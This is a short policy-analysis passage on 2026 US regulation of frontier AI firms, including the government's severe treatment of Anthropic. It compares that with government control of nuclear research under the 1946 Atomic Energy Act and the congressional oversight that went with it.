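In 2026 AI is moving very fast and rivalry with China is strong, so the theory predicts strict rules. American policy only partly fits that prediction. The written rules are mild, with disclosure laws in two states and a voluntary federal process, but the government has treated Anthropic severely. Officials seem to have wanted control without a system for exercising it. Johansen and Kruck doubted that even strict regulation would last, and warned that state control could militarize an industry and weaken the firms whose independence made them useful.

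The trade-off may be milder than the theory suggests. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear weapons research under government ownership, but the University of California continued to run the Los Alamos laboratory, which kept attracting leading physicists. Congress also kept a check on the executive by creating a joint committee and requiring the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". No congressional committee has that right over frontier AI. However, the joint committee grew close to the program it oversaw and became one of the strongest advocates of nuclear power before Congress abolished it in 1977.
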